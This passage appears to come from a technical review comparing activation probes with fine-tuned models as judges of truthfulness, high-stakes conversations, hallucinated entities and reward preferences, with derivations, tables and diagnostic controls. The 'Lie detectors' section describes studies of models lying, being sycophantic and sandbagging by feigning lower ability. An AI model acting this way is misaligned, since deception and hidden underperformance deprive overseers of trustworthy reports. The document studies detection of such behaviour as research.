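More varied training data also helped the fine-tuned model. When Liu and colleagues trained on a single task, the probe was more accurate than fine-tuning, which they note agrees with GENIES, though fine-tuning was slightly ahead when that task was TruthfulQA. With more tasks, fine-tuning was much more accurate than the probe. A fine-tuned model's reliance on source-specific cues therefore depends partly on its training data, and a developer who can label several kinds of data may be able to reduce it without switching to a probe.

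### Detecting high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained judges to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the judges on about 8,000 examples generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test datasets, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes.

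For the fine-tuned judges, the researchers gave each language model a linear output head and trained the whole network. Their main probe reads layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe computes

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta_v^\top a_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q^\top a_t}}{\sum_u e^{\theta_q^\top a_u}}.$$

The direction $\theta_v$ gives each token a score, and $\theta_q$ determines how much that token counts. McKenzie and colleagues call this an attention probe. Because the weights $\alpha_t$ depend on the activations, it is slightly more flexible than a linear probe. It also uses the whole conversation, and they found that a linear probe on the last token did consistently worse.

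The probe's mean AUROC on the six targets was 0.916, higher than a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B's and lower than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model baseline caught 55%.

These comparisons are not matched for model size, because the probe uses a model with 70 billion parameters and the fine-tuned models have at most 12 billion. McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the 70B model, citing technical limitations. Their probe on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a mean AUROC of 0.887. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the 70B probe's 0.916, so fine-tuning beat probing by more than 0.029 on the same model.

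The probe may have outperformed Gemma-3-12B because Gemma was poorly trained. Updating Gemma's weights after fewer examples raised its AUROC from below 0.7 to about 0.9 on the development split of ToolACE, a dataset of conversations in which a model uses software tools. The researchers used the better setting for the final comparison, but they still suspect they did not tune Gemma enough. Results for fine-tuned models also varied substantially with the random seed.

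Two of the six datasets were not used to develop the judges, and the results on them conflict. On the dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, the probe beat every baseline except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental health conversations, it did worse than almost all of them. McKenzie and colleagues could not explain the second result. For the first, they suggest that the boundary between high and low stakes is vague in that dataset and that different models may place it differently. The two best judges there, the prompted model and the probe, both used Llama-3.3-70B, so the probe's success may come from the larger model rather than from probing.

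Their hand-written tests also show that single words could mislead the probe, which is a reason to doubt that it had found a clean concept of high stakes. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The probe was not just matching words, though, because a classifier based only on word statistics did much worse on the six datasets.

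Averaging the scores of the probe and a language-model judge often gave better results than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, so their errors must differ to some extent. On most of the GENIES shifts, by contrast, the two judges did well and badly on the same targets. But the judges here used different networks, which could explain the different errors whether or not one of them relies on a concept.

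### Lie detectors and new kinds of lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did not test a probe in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, so their results bear only on the claim about trained output heads. They looked for examples of models saying things they had reason to know were false. For factual lies, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure (for example, while it played a company's press officer), and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. Other settings involved sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) and sandbagging (hiding an ability). GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate examples and changed about a quarter of the labels.

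Hopkins and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with A or B. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per run, and tested on the rest. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the result of asking the original model, and more training did not help.

Transfer depended on how similar the conversations looked. A detector trained on a model's false denials that it could draw ASCII art worked well on deliberately bad chess moves, where the model also claims to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. The claim about trained output heads predicts this kind of pattern.

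The researchers offer three explanations but did not look inside the networks to decide between them. One is that the model has no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, earlier examples have taught the model that the starred option in a multiple-choice question is correct. The model then picks a starred option that is wrong and justifies its choice from the content of the question. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, training cannot teach the model to report it. In support of this explanation, models detected lies better when asked about another AI's transcript than about their own behaviour.

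Some of the "lies" may also be reflexes with no strategy behind them, as when a model that is unsure of an answer changes it because of how the user phrased the question. The labels for self-sycophancy, where a model favours its own earlier output, were especially unstable, and GPT-5's review changed 46% of them. A detector trained on such labels may learn only to detect agreement.

Playing a role, such as a press officer, may also change what the model believes. Its answer could then contradict its neutral answer without being a lie, and the label would be wrong. The detector would then learn to recognise a change of context, which would explain why training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

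If either of the last two explanations is right, the examples don't share a single concept of lying that a better method could find, and a probe trained on them might also fail. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a judge that depends on surface features, but it doesn't show that a general concept was available instead. However, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, could predict the labels with prompting alone, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

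Combining lie types in the training data did not improve transfer, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that variety helps. Either of two differences between the studies could explain this. Correctness means much the same thing in all of Liu and colleagues' datasets, while a sycophantic answer and a deliberately bad chess move may have little in common inside a model. The studies also differ in scale, since Hopkins and colleagues had 12 settings in total and trained on half of the lie types.

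### Easy questions, hard questions and invented names

When the target is close to the source, the choice of method makes little difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* trained Llama-2-70B on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. It compared putting a few examples in the prompt, training a linear probe, and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision. It measured transfer with the "supervision gap recovered":

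$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. They differ in whether the model was trained on easy questions, trained on hard questions, or not trained at all. If the untrained model scores 50%, and training raises this to 58% with easy questions and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 80%.

Easy examples in the prompt recovered 70% to 100% of the gap for each of six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, is 72% plus or minus 93 percentage points. The recovered share varied by method, but it remained high across datasets for prompt examples and QLoRA, which the paper calls its two most effective methods.

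The paper also compares the probe and QLoRA with no shift at all, giving each 160 randomly chosen training examples:

| Dataset | Linear probe | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 89.48% | 89.47% |
| High-school and college science and mathematics (MMLU) | 53.01% | 52.77% |
| Yes-or-no trivia (StrategyQA) | 68.79% | 66.36% |

The probe scores higher each time, but its leads on the first two tasks are so small that they are ties. On StrategyQA, QLoRA reached 75.09% when the researchers trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, an option the probe did not have.

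The paper suggests that training on easy data may lead a model to answer from representations of truthfulness, which should not depend on difficulty. This resembles the concept explanation, but it would apply to QLoRA and prompting as much as to a probe. If it is right, a fine-tuned model can also use a general concept, and the head claim would fail for this kind of shift. The paper did not test the suggestion by examining the activations.

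*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compares two very closely matched judges trained to find invented names, dates and citations in a model's answers. Both used Llama-3.3-70B, the same labels and a linear layer reading from the same depth, about 95% of the way through the network. The only major difference was that one judge also had LoRA adapters trained in the earlier layers, with a small penalty for changing how the model writes. AUROC on long answers was 0.87 for the plain probe and 0.90 with LoRA. The test answers were the same kind as those used in training, so the result shows how much freezing the network lowers performance on familiar data, not how well either judge transfers.

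### Large shifts from a narrow source

Probes show their largest advantage in image recognition. For each pretrained image network, *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) trained a linear probe and a LoRA version to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. Both used the same training images, and all the fake ones came from one version of Stable Diffusion. The paper then tested both on Chameleon, a collection of images found in everyday use.

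With a rank-8 adapter, LoRA's accuracy on Chameleon was 88.0%, 63.5% and 71.8% for three networks, while the probes scored 93.0%, 95.9% and 91.4%. The paper concludes that LoRA learned traces peculiar to the one generator and overwrote broader knowledge from pretraining. This is the same claim that is made about trained output heads, applied to another field, and the size of the gaps makes it plausible. However, on the first network, a rank-4 adapter, which can change the network less, scored only 81.7%. If overwriting were the whole problem, we would expect the smaller adapter to do less damage than the rank-8 one. Also, a signal that separates real from generated images does not have to resemble a model's representation of truth.

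Keeping the network frozen does not guarantee transfer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained linear probes to detect incorrect answers on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. The probes did poorly, and the result was clearly meaningful only when the third dataset was TriviaQA. Training a few artificial prompt tokens along with the probe usually helped on familiar data but did not solve the transfer problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models also performed poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

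The training examples can also matter more than the method. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear output heads on a frozen network to judge image captions. Retraining the judge on verified captions from the model it would supervise made it better at choosing captions but less accurate on the benchmark. So two probes on the same frozen network can pick up different signals, and the one with the higher benchmark score may be the less useful judge.

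*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested ways to identify how fine-tuning had changed a model's behaviour. A small non-linear probe beat two kinds of trained adapter in one of three unfamiliar settings, but the better adapter beat the probe in the other two.

### Which judge was more accurate

These results favour fine-tuning when labelled data from many tasks is available, with the original model's direct answer as a baseline. A probe is most worth trying when all the labels come from one narrow source and the target task is very different. The concept explanation is most relevant in that case, but other causes are also hardest to rule out there, because a model fine-tuned on a narrow source can go wrong in many ways.

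| Comparison | Source and target | Matched? | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIES | One dataset to a different one, 15 shifts | Same network and data | Probe on average, because of two shifts |
| Liu and colleagues | TruthfulQA to eight other datasets | Same network and data | Fine-tuned, by 2 points over the better probe |
| Liu and colleagues | One task to three others | Same network and data | Probe |
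| Liu and colleagues | 14 tasks to three others | Same network and data | Fine-tuned, by 7 points over the better probe |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Synthetic to existing conversations | 70B probe, fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B | Probe |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Synthetic to existing conversations | Llama-3.1-8B for both | Fine-tuned, by at least 0.03 AUROC |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Some lie types to others | No probe | None; fine-tuned AUROC 0.70–0.75 |
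| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* | Random questions, no shift | Same network and data | Two ties; probe ahead by 2 points on StrategyQA |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long answers, no shift | Same network, data and depth | Fine-tuned, by 0.03 AUROC |
| *Simplicity Prevails* | One image generator to everyday images | Same network and data | Probe, by 5 to 32 points |
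| *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* | Three unfamiliar settings | Non-linear probe | Probe in one, adapter in two |

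## Simpler reasons a probe may transfer better

A probe trained on one narrow source can beat a fine-tuned model on a distant target even when neither has learned a general concept. The gap may come from the formula that turns labelled examples into a direction, from damage that fine-tuning does to the network's activations, or from an output head that gives useful features too little weight. If a developer changes one part of the training at a time, the results should differ depending on the cause.

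### Two probes on the same activations

Suppose a network has only two activations, and the label $y$ is $+1$ for a good answer and $-1$ for a bad one. The first activation, $c$, carries a concept and averages $y$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The second, $s$, carries a cue such as length. In the source data it averages $0.6y$, with noise of standard deviation only 0.2, so the cue is smaller than the concept but much more reliable. In the target data the cue reverses, averaging $-0.6y$.

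A linear classifier adds up the activations with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ and predicts a good answer if the total is positive. If $m$ is the size of an activation's average and $\sigma$ is its noise, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c m_c \pm w_s m_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2\sigma_c^2 + w_s^2\sigma_s^2}}\right),$$

with a plus sign on the source data and a minus sign on the target data. $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

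The most accurate linear classifier for the source data divides each average by the square of its noise, which gives weights of 1 and $0.6/0.04 = 15$. It correctly classifies 99.9% of the source examples but about 0.6% of the target examples. Logistic regression finds nearly the same weights if it has enough source data. The mass-mean direction doesn't adjust for noise, so its weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.6. It correctly classifies about 91% of the source examples and 74% of the target examples.

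Suppose a fine-tuned model also ends up with weights of 1 and 15. The mass-mean probe would then be 73 points more accurate on the target. This gap wouldn't show that probes find concepts while fine-tuning finds cues, because logistic regression on the frozen activations is also a probe, and it fails as badly as the fine-tuned model. The pattern is similar in the GENIES shift from short to long responses, where LoRA was wrong on nearly every pair and the mass-mean probe was right on about 60%.

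The mass-mean direction does well here only because the concept has the larger average. The second row below swaps the two averages, and the third also swaps the noise.

| Concept: average, noise | Cue: average, noise | Best source classifier: source, target | Mass-mean: source, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.2 | 99.9%, 0.6% | 91%, 74% |
| 0.6, 1 | 1, 0.2 | over 99.9%, under 0.1% | 98%, 16% |
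| 0.6, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 99.9%, 99.4% | 91%, 26% |

When the cue reverses, the mass-mean direction beats chance only if $m_c^2 > m_s^2$, while the best source classifier does so only if $m_c^2/\sigma_c^2 > m_s^2/\sigma_s^2$. So averaging favours the feature that is largest in the activations, logistic regression favours the one that most reliably predicts the label in the source data, and either feature can be the concept. Whether a probe transfers therefore depends on how prominent the concept is and how the probe fits its direction, and freezing the network does not guarantee transfer.

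Even rescaling one activation can change how well a probe transfers. Halving the first activation, including both its average and its noise, reduces the mass-mean direction's accuracy on the target from 74% to 35%, although no information is lost and the best source classifier is exactly as accurate as before.

The 74% is also weaker evidence of a concept than it looks. A classifier that used only $c$ would be right on 84% of examples in both datasets, so the mass-mean direction still relies partly on the cue. And $c$ may not be truth or quality, since another cue shared by both datasets would give the same numbers.

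### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning also changes the activations. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can make a fine-tuned model transfer worse than a linear probe, even when the source data contain no misleading cue.

They analyse a simple network in which a matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and an output head $v$ turns the features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. If the correct output for a source example is $y$, one training step of size $\eta$ on the squared error changes the matrix by

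$$\Delta B = -2\eta\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,v x^\top.$$

The features of some other input $u$ then change by

$$\Delta B\,u = -2\eta\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,(x^\top u)\,v.$$

A randomly initialised head makes large errors at first, so the early training steps can change the features a lot, moving them along the head's arbitrary weights $v$. But if an input is orthogonal to the source examples, $x^\top u$ is zero and its features do not change. Training fits the head to the altered features of the source data, so its weights no longer suit the target data, whose features are partly unaltered.

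For example, let the correct output be $x_1 + x_2$, and let the pretrained network have one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which already equals the correct output. In the source data, $x_2$ is always zero. A probe trained on this data learns the head weight $v = 1$ and is correct on every input.

Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant, here at $-1$, and training stops once $vb_1 = 1$. This gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$, while $b_2$ stays at 1. The model then computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which is perfect on the source data and wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero. Starting from $v = 2$ instead gives $x_1 + 1.82x_2$.

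The underlying problem in this result is that the head and the features adjust to each other on source data alone. Large early gradients, which people often blame for the damage to the network, are only part of the explanation. The damage still happens when the head starts at zero and so sends no gradient into the network on the first step.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the fine-tuned model's target error at every moment of training:

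$$\sqrt{L_{\text{target}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the mean squared error, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the target inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The network has $k$ features, and $\cos\theta_{\max}$ increases as those features depend more on directions missing from the source data. The correct function of the input is $w_\star$. The term $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the correct head $v_\star$, where $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. The error in the pretrained features is $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem gives no useful bound.

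Kumar and colleagues also prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's target error becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's. When the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower error on the source data because it can correct the features for that data, while a probe leaves them fixed.

This comparison assumes that the same head weights are right for both source and target. Feature distortion is therefore compatible with a shared direction, and is mainly an alternative to the head claim. The fine-tuned model in the example above fails because $x_2$ never varied during training, without relying on any source-specific cue.

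### Results on images, and fitting the head first

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifts in image classification, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings. They also tried a remedy that follows from the role of $\varphi$ in the bound. They first fit the head on the frozen network, then fine-tuned everything. In the numerical example, the head would start at $v = 1$, so the error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing.

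| Method | Mean source accuracy | Mean target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe was ahead on eight of the ten targets, all except two datasets built to imitate the source closely. Three shifts account for most of the average lead, as two shifts do in GENIES, but the median lead here is still about 4.5 points.

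Overtraining does not explain the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to choose the best learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. The quality of the original features mattered, as the theory predicts. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning beat the probe by 71% to 66% on a target where the probe had been ahead with the stronger network.

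The evidence for the mechanism itself is less clear. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of target images by 0.0167. In the linear theory, the features of an input at right angles to the source data do not move at all, so the roughly 13% greater movement for source images fits the theory only loosely. Fitting the head first had a much larger effect, cutting the movement to 0.0011 for source images and 0.0009 for target images, and it also improved transfer.

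Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to transformers and to LoRA. They approximate training by a linear expansion around the starting network, in which the features of an input change by

$$\phi^{\text{new}}(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i.$$

$V_0$ is the starting head, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for source example $i$, and $\Theta$ measures how strongly a training step on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. A fitted head makes $\delta_i$ small, so the features move less.

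A second reason is that training a head on a frozen network makes its weights much larger, and a large head can correct the output with a small change in the features. The feature changes grow in proportion to the head's size, but their effect on the output grows with the square of its size. A large head's probabilities can be badly calibrated, but a single rescaling of the outputs can correct this.

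Fitting the head first does not help with a spurious cue. In the two-feature example, the fitted head would start with weights of 1 and 15 and already be wrong on nearly all the target data.

### Useful features behind a biased output

A fine-tuned model may still have useful features even when its answers are poor. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained image networks on data with strong misleading cues, then checked what the activations still contained.

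In Kirichenko and colleagues' main example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and the trained network was right on 73.8% of the images in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, that rose to 93.7%. They also trained a network on images with no exceptions to the pattern. It scored 38.4% on its worst group and 94% with grey backgrounds, almost the same as a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

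They then discarded the output layer and trained a new one on a small balanced set, in which the cue no longer predicted the label. They left the network's other weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in each dataset.

| Task | Misleading cue | Original output layer | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
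| Whether two sentences contradict each other | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The gains are smaller on the last two tasks, which use BERT, an early language model. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because the cue had been helping on most examples.

The outputs of these networks did follow cues in the training data, which supports part of the head claim. But their activations kept the information needed for better answers, and the problem lay largely in the last layer's weights. Feature distortion would be a problem earlier in the network. A developer can test which problem a fine-tuned model has by training a new linear layer on its activations, using a few labelled examples in which the suspected cue doesn't predict the label. If accuracy recovers, the useful features survived.

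The balanced examples are essential to this test because the cue would be as useful for training a new layer on the original source data as it was for training the old one. Last-layer retraining therefore does not explain why a probe trained on narrow source data would do better than a model fine-tuned on the same data.

The activations do not always retain the features. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a digit in the top half and a second object in the bottom half, where the label depended on the object. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, they could not recover the object well from the activations if it was a photograph of a car or truck, but they could if it was simpler, such as another digit or a piece of clothing.

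### Reward models that stay close to the original network

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) cites last-layer retraining as a reason to freeze a reward model's network and update only its head. Direct comparisons on preference data have had more mixed results.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared three ways of training a reward model from Gemma-2B. One froze the network and trained a small non-linear head. Another used LoRA with a randomly initialised linear head. Their own method, GRM, also used LoRA but kept the original next-word output beside the new head and trained both:

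$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ rewards the network for giving high probability to the preferred response. Although its weight $\alpha$ is only 0.01, the term discourages changes that would damage the network's ability to produce text. The table gives accuracy on the source data and on two unfamiliar sets of preferences.

| Training pairs | Method | Source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
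|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen network | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen network | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
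| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The frozen network beat ordinary fine-tuning only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues treat this as a sign of feature distortion, but the two methods tied on MT-Bench with that much data. With more data of the same kind, fine-tuning did better in every comparison, so unstable training explains the frozen network's one win more easily than a concept that only the probe can use.

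GRM's gains come partly from preserving features. Yang and colleagues tried a version that computed the text loss on ordinary web text, books and papers instead of the preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, halfway between ordinary fine-tuning and full GRM, so about half of the improvement there came without extra training on the preferred responses. The other half may come from what the network learns by imitating them.

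Other comparisons also show that freezing parameters does not always help. *GRAM* (2025) reports that freezing some of a reward model's parameters raised its score on the benchmark RewardBench by 2.6 points at 8 billion parameters, but brought no similar gain at 3 billion. It also reports that freezing could lower accuracy on familiar data. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), which judges generated images, training the whole network beat training only a head on the frozen network by 5.3 to 9.5 points on four benchmarks.

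Small differences in how a judge computes its score can also affect transfer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that have a linear head with ones that derive the score from the probabilities a language model gives to the response. Even when both kinds share the same network, data and loss, those with a linear head transfer better, especially when the wording changes. This difference alone could produce a gap between a probe and a fine-tuned judge that has no linear head.

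Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested feature preservation more directly. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from a smaller model, using prompts and responses from one dataset, HelpSteer3. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving the last layer's activations away from those of a frozen copy of the original network:

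$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\big((h_t - h_t^{\text{original}})^2\big)$$

The mean is over all activations at the response tokens, and the penalty applies to both responses in a pair. Le and colleagues then froze the trained reward models and fitted a linear probe to each model's activations, using correct HelpSteer3 labels.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
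|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| ANCHOR reward model | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
| Probe on the ordinary model | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| Probe on the ANCHOR model | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |

The probe gained 4.12, 4.89 and 0.92 points when it used the ANCHOR model's activations, so preserving the original activations left more information about preferences that a linear classifier could use. The ordinary model's weakness on Anthropic Helpful also extended beyond its output head, because a new linear layer trained with better labels did hardly any better. However, that layer was trained only on source data, so it may have learned the same cues. Le and colleagues did not report results for a probe on the original network, which would be the most useful comparison for testing the concept explanation.

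Stopping training early brought part of the benefit, raising accuracy by 2.3 points on Anthropic Helpful and 1.5 on UltraFeedback, compared with 6.7 and 3.1 for ANCHOR. Less movement was not always better, since the strongest penalty tested kept the activations closest to the original but gave worse accuracy on all three datasets than the weakest one. In a repeat of the experiment with a Qwen model, ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful and ordinary training scored 59.4%.

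Noisy labels explain little of ANCHOR's remaining error on unfamiliar datasets. Averaged across all the datasets, a model trained on correct source labels was still 5.2 points less accurate than one trained on correct target labels. Neither model used the ANCHOR penalty, so distorted features may account for part of the difference. The datasets also come from annotators with different criteria, so "better" means something slightly different in each, and no judge can learn the target's criteria from source data that do not contain them. The experiments do not separate the effects of distorted features and differing criteria.

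### Controls and what their results mean

These experiments suggest six controls for anyone who has measured a gap between a probe and a fine-tuned model. The gap "closes" if the weaker of the two improves until both are about equally accurate on the target.

| Control | Result that suggests a simpler cause | Meaning of the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear output head on the frozen network, with the fine-tuned model's loss and data | It fails like the fine-tuned model, so the fitting method or the layer is responsible | It transfers like the probe, so changing the network did the harm |
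| Read the same layer with both judges | The gap closes, so depth explains it | The cause lies elsewhere |
| Match the number of trainable parameters | The gap closes, so the fine-tuned model had too much freedom for the amount of data | Size alone does not explain the gap |
| Stop fine-tuning early | An early checkpoint matches the probe, so training ran too long | The problem begins early in training |
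| Fit the head first, then fine-tune | The gap closes, so the random head probably distorted the features | The fitted head may already follow a cue, or later training learns one |
| Score the target with random directions | Many do as well as the probe, so its direction is not special | The probe has found something related to the label |

The frozen linear head is the best place to start, because it takes little compute and separates two large groups of causes. It should use the same loss as the fine-tuned model. If the probe is a mass-mean direction, a logistic regression on the same activations is also worth adding, since the two-feature example shows how much the two methods can differ.

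A probe may transfer better because researchers can choose which layer it reads. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that a probe's depth affects which signals it extracts. Many studies select the probe's layer from dozens, while the output head must use the last one. A fair comparison either puts the probe at the last layer or attaches the output head at the probe's layer, with the LoRA adapters below it. Researchers should choose the layer using source data only, because choosing it by target accuracy lets the probe benefit from target data that was not used in fine-tuning.

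A head trained on a frozen model can still be large, so parameter counts need a separate check. In a network with 4,096 activations per token, a linear probe has 4,097 trainable parameters. The smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single square matrix has 8,192, and a typical run adapts many matrices at higher rank. But the head on the frozen image model in *DiT-Reward* has about 10 million parameters, and the non-linear head that Yang and colleagues put on Gemma has about 2 million, so results from either are only indirect evidence about linear probes.

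For early stopping, the developer should choose the checkpoint using source validation data and then, as a separate diagnostic, plot the target accuracy of every checkpoint. Head-first fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate, which by itself makes the features change less, so the developer should compare it with ordinary fine-tuning at the same low rate.

Comparing a probe with random directions is easy to forget, but it can change how the probe's transfer is interpreted. The source labels should decide which end of each random direction counts as positive, as they do for the probe. In the first version of the two-feature example, the mass-mean direction classifies 74% of the target data correctly, and half of all random directions oriented this way do at least as well. A real network has thousands of activations, most of them unrelated to the label, so random directions will usually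 do worse. Activations also vary much more along some directions than others, and a uniformly random direction may miss the ones that matter. A stricter comparison shuffles the source labels, recomputes the mass-mean direction, and repeats this a few hundred times to see how often chance alone matches the probe.

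## Looking for one truth direction that works across tasks

If a probe's advantage remains after these controls, the next step is to look for the general direction that the concept explanation depends on, starting with truth. Probes trained on short statements that are clearly true or false usually transfer well to other simple statements. They are much less reliable on harder tasks and barely better than chance on some kinds of lies.

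### The transfer matrix

The basic tool is a table called a transfer matrix. A researcher trains a probe on each of several datasets and tests every probe on all of them. Each row holds the results for one training dataset, and each column holds the results for one test dataset. The diagonal entries show how well each probe does on the kind of data it was trained on, and the other entries show how well it transfers to the other datasets.

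High values in every entry would support both the existence claim and the recovery claim. If the diagonal is high and the other entries are near 0.5, the activations separate true from false in every dataset, but no probe finds a direction that works on the other datasets. That counts against the recovery claim and leaves the existence claim open. To test existence, the researcher adds a row for a probe trained on all the datasets together, then repeats the joint training, leaving out each dataset in turn.

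### Simple true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark compared transfer in three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their training statements were about which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The test sets also included translations of Spanish words, compound statements and claims about companies.

In the two larger models, every type of probe trained on a mix of "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so it is hard to think of a superficial cue that would work on both.

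Transfer improved with model size, and plots of the activations suggest why. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". We would expect this if the model mainly encoded whether the first number is bigger, since a bigger first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both comparisons.

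A probe might also detect probable text rather than true text. For the Spanish translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the log-probability that the 70B model gave the statement. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. These probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The truth probes must therefore use something besides probability. They may still detect what people commonly believe rather than what is true, since the statements were too uncontroversial to distinguish the two.

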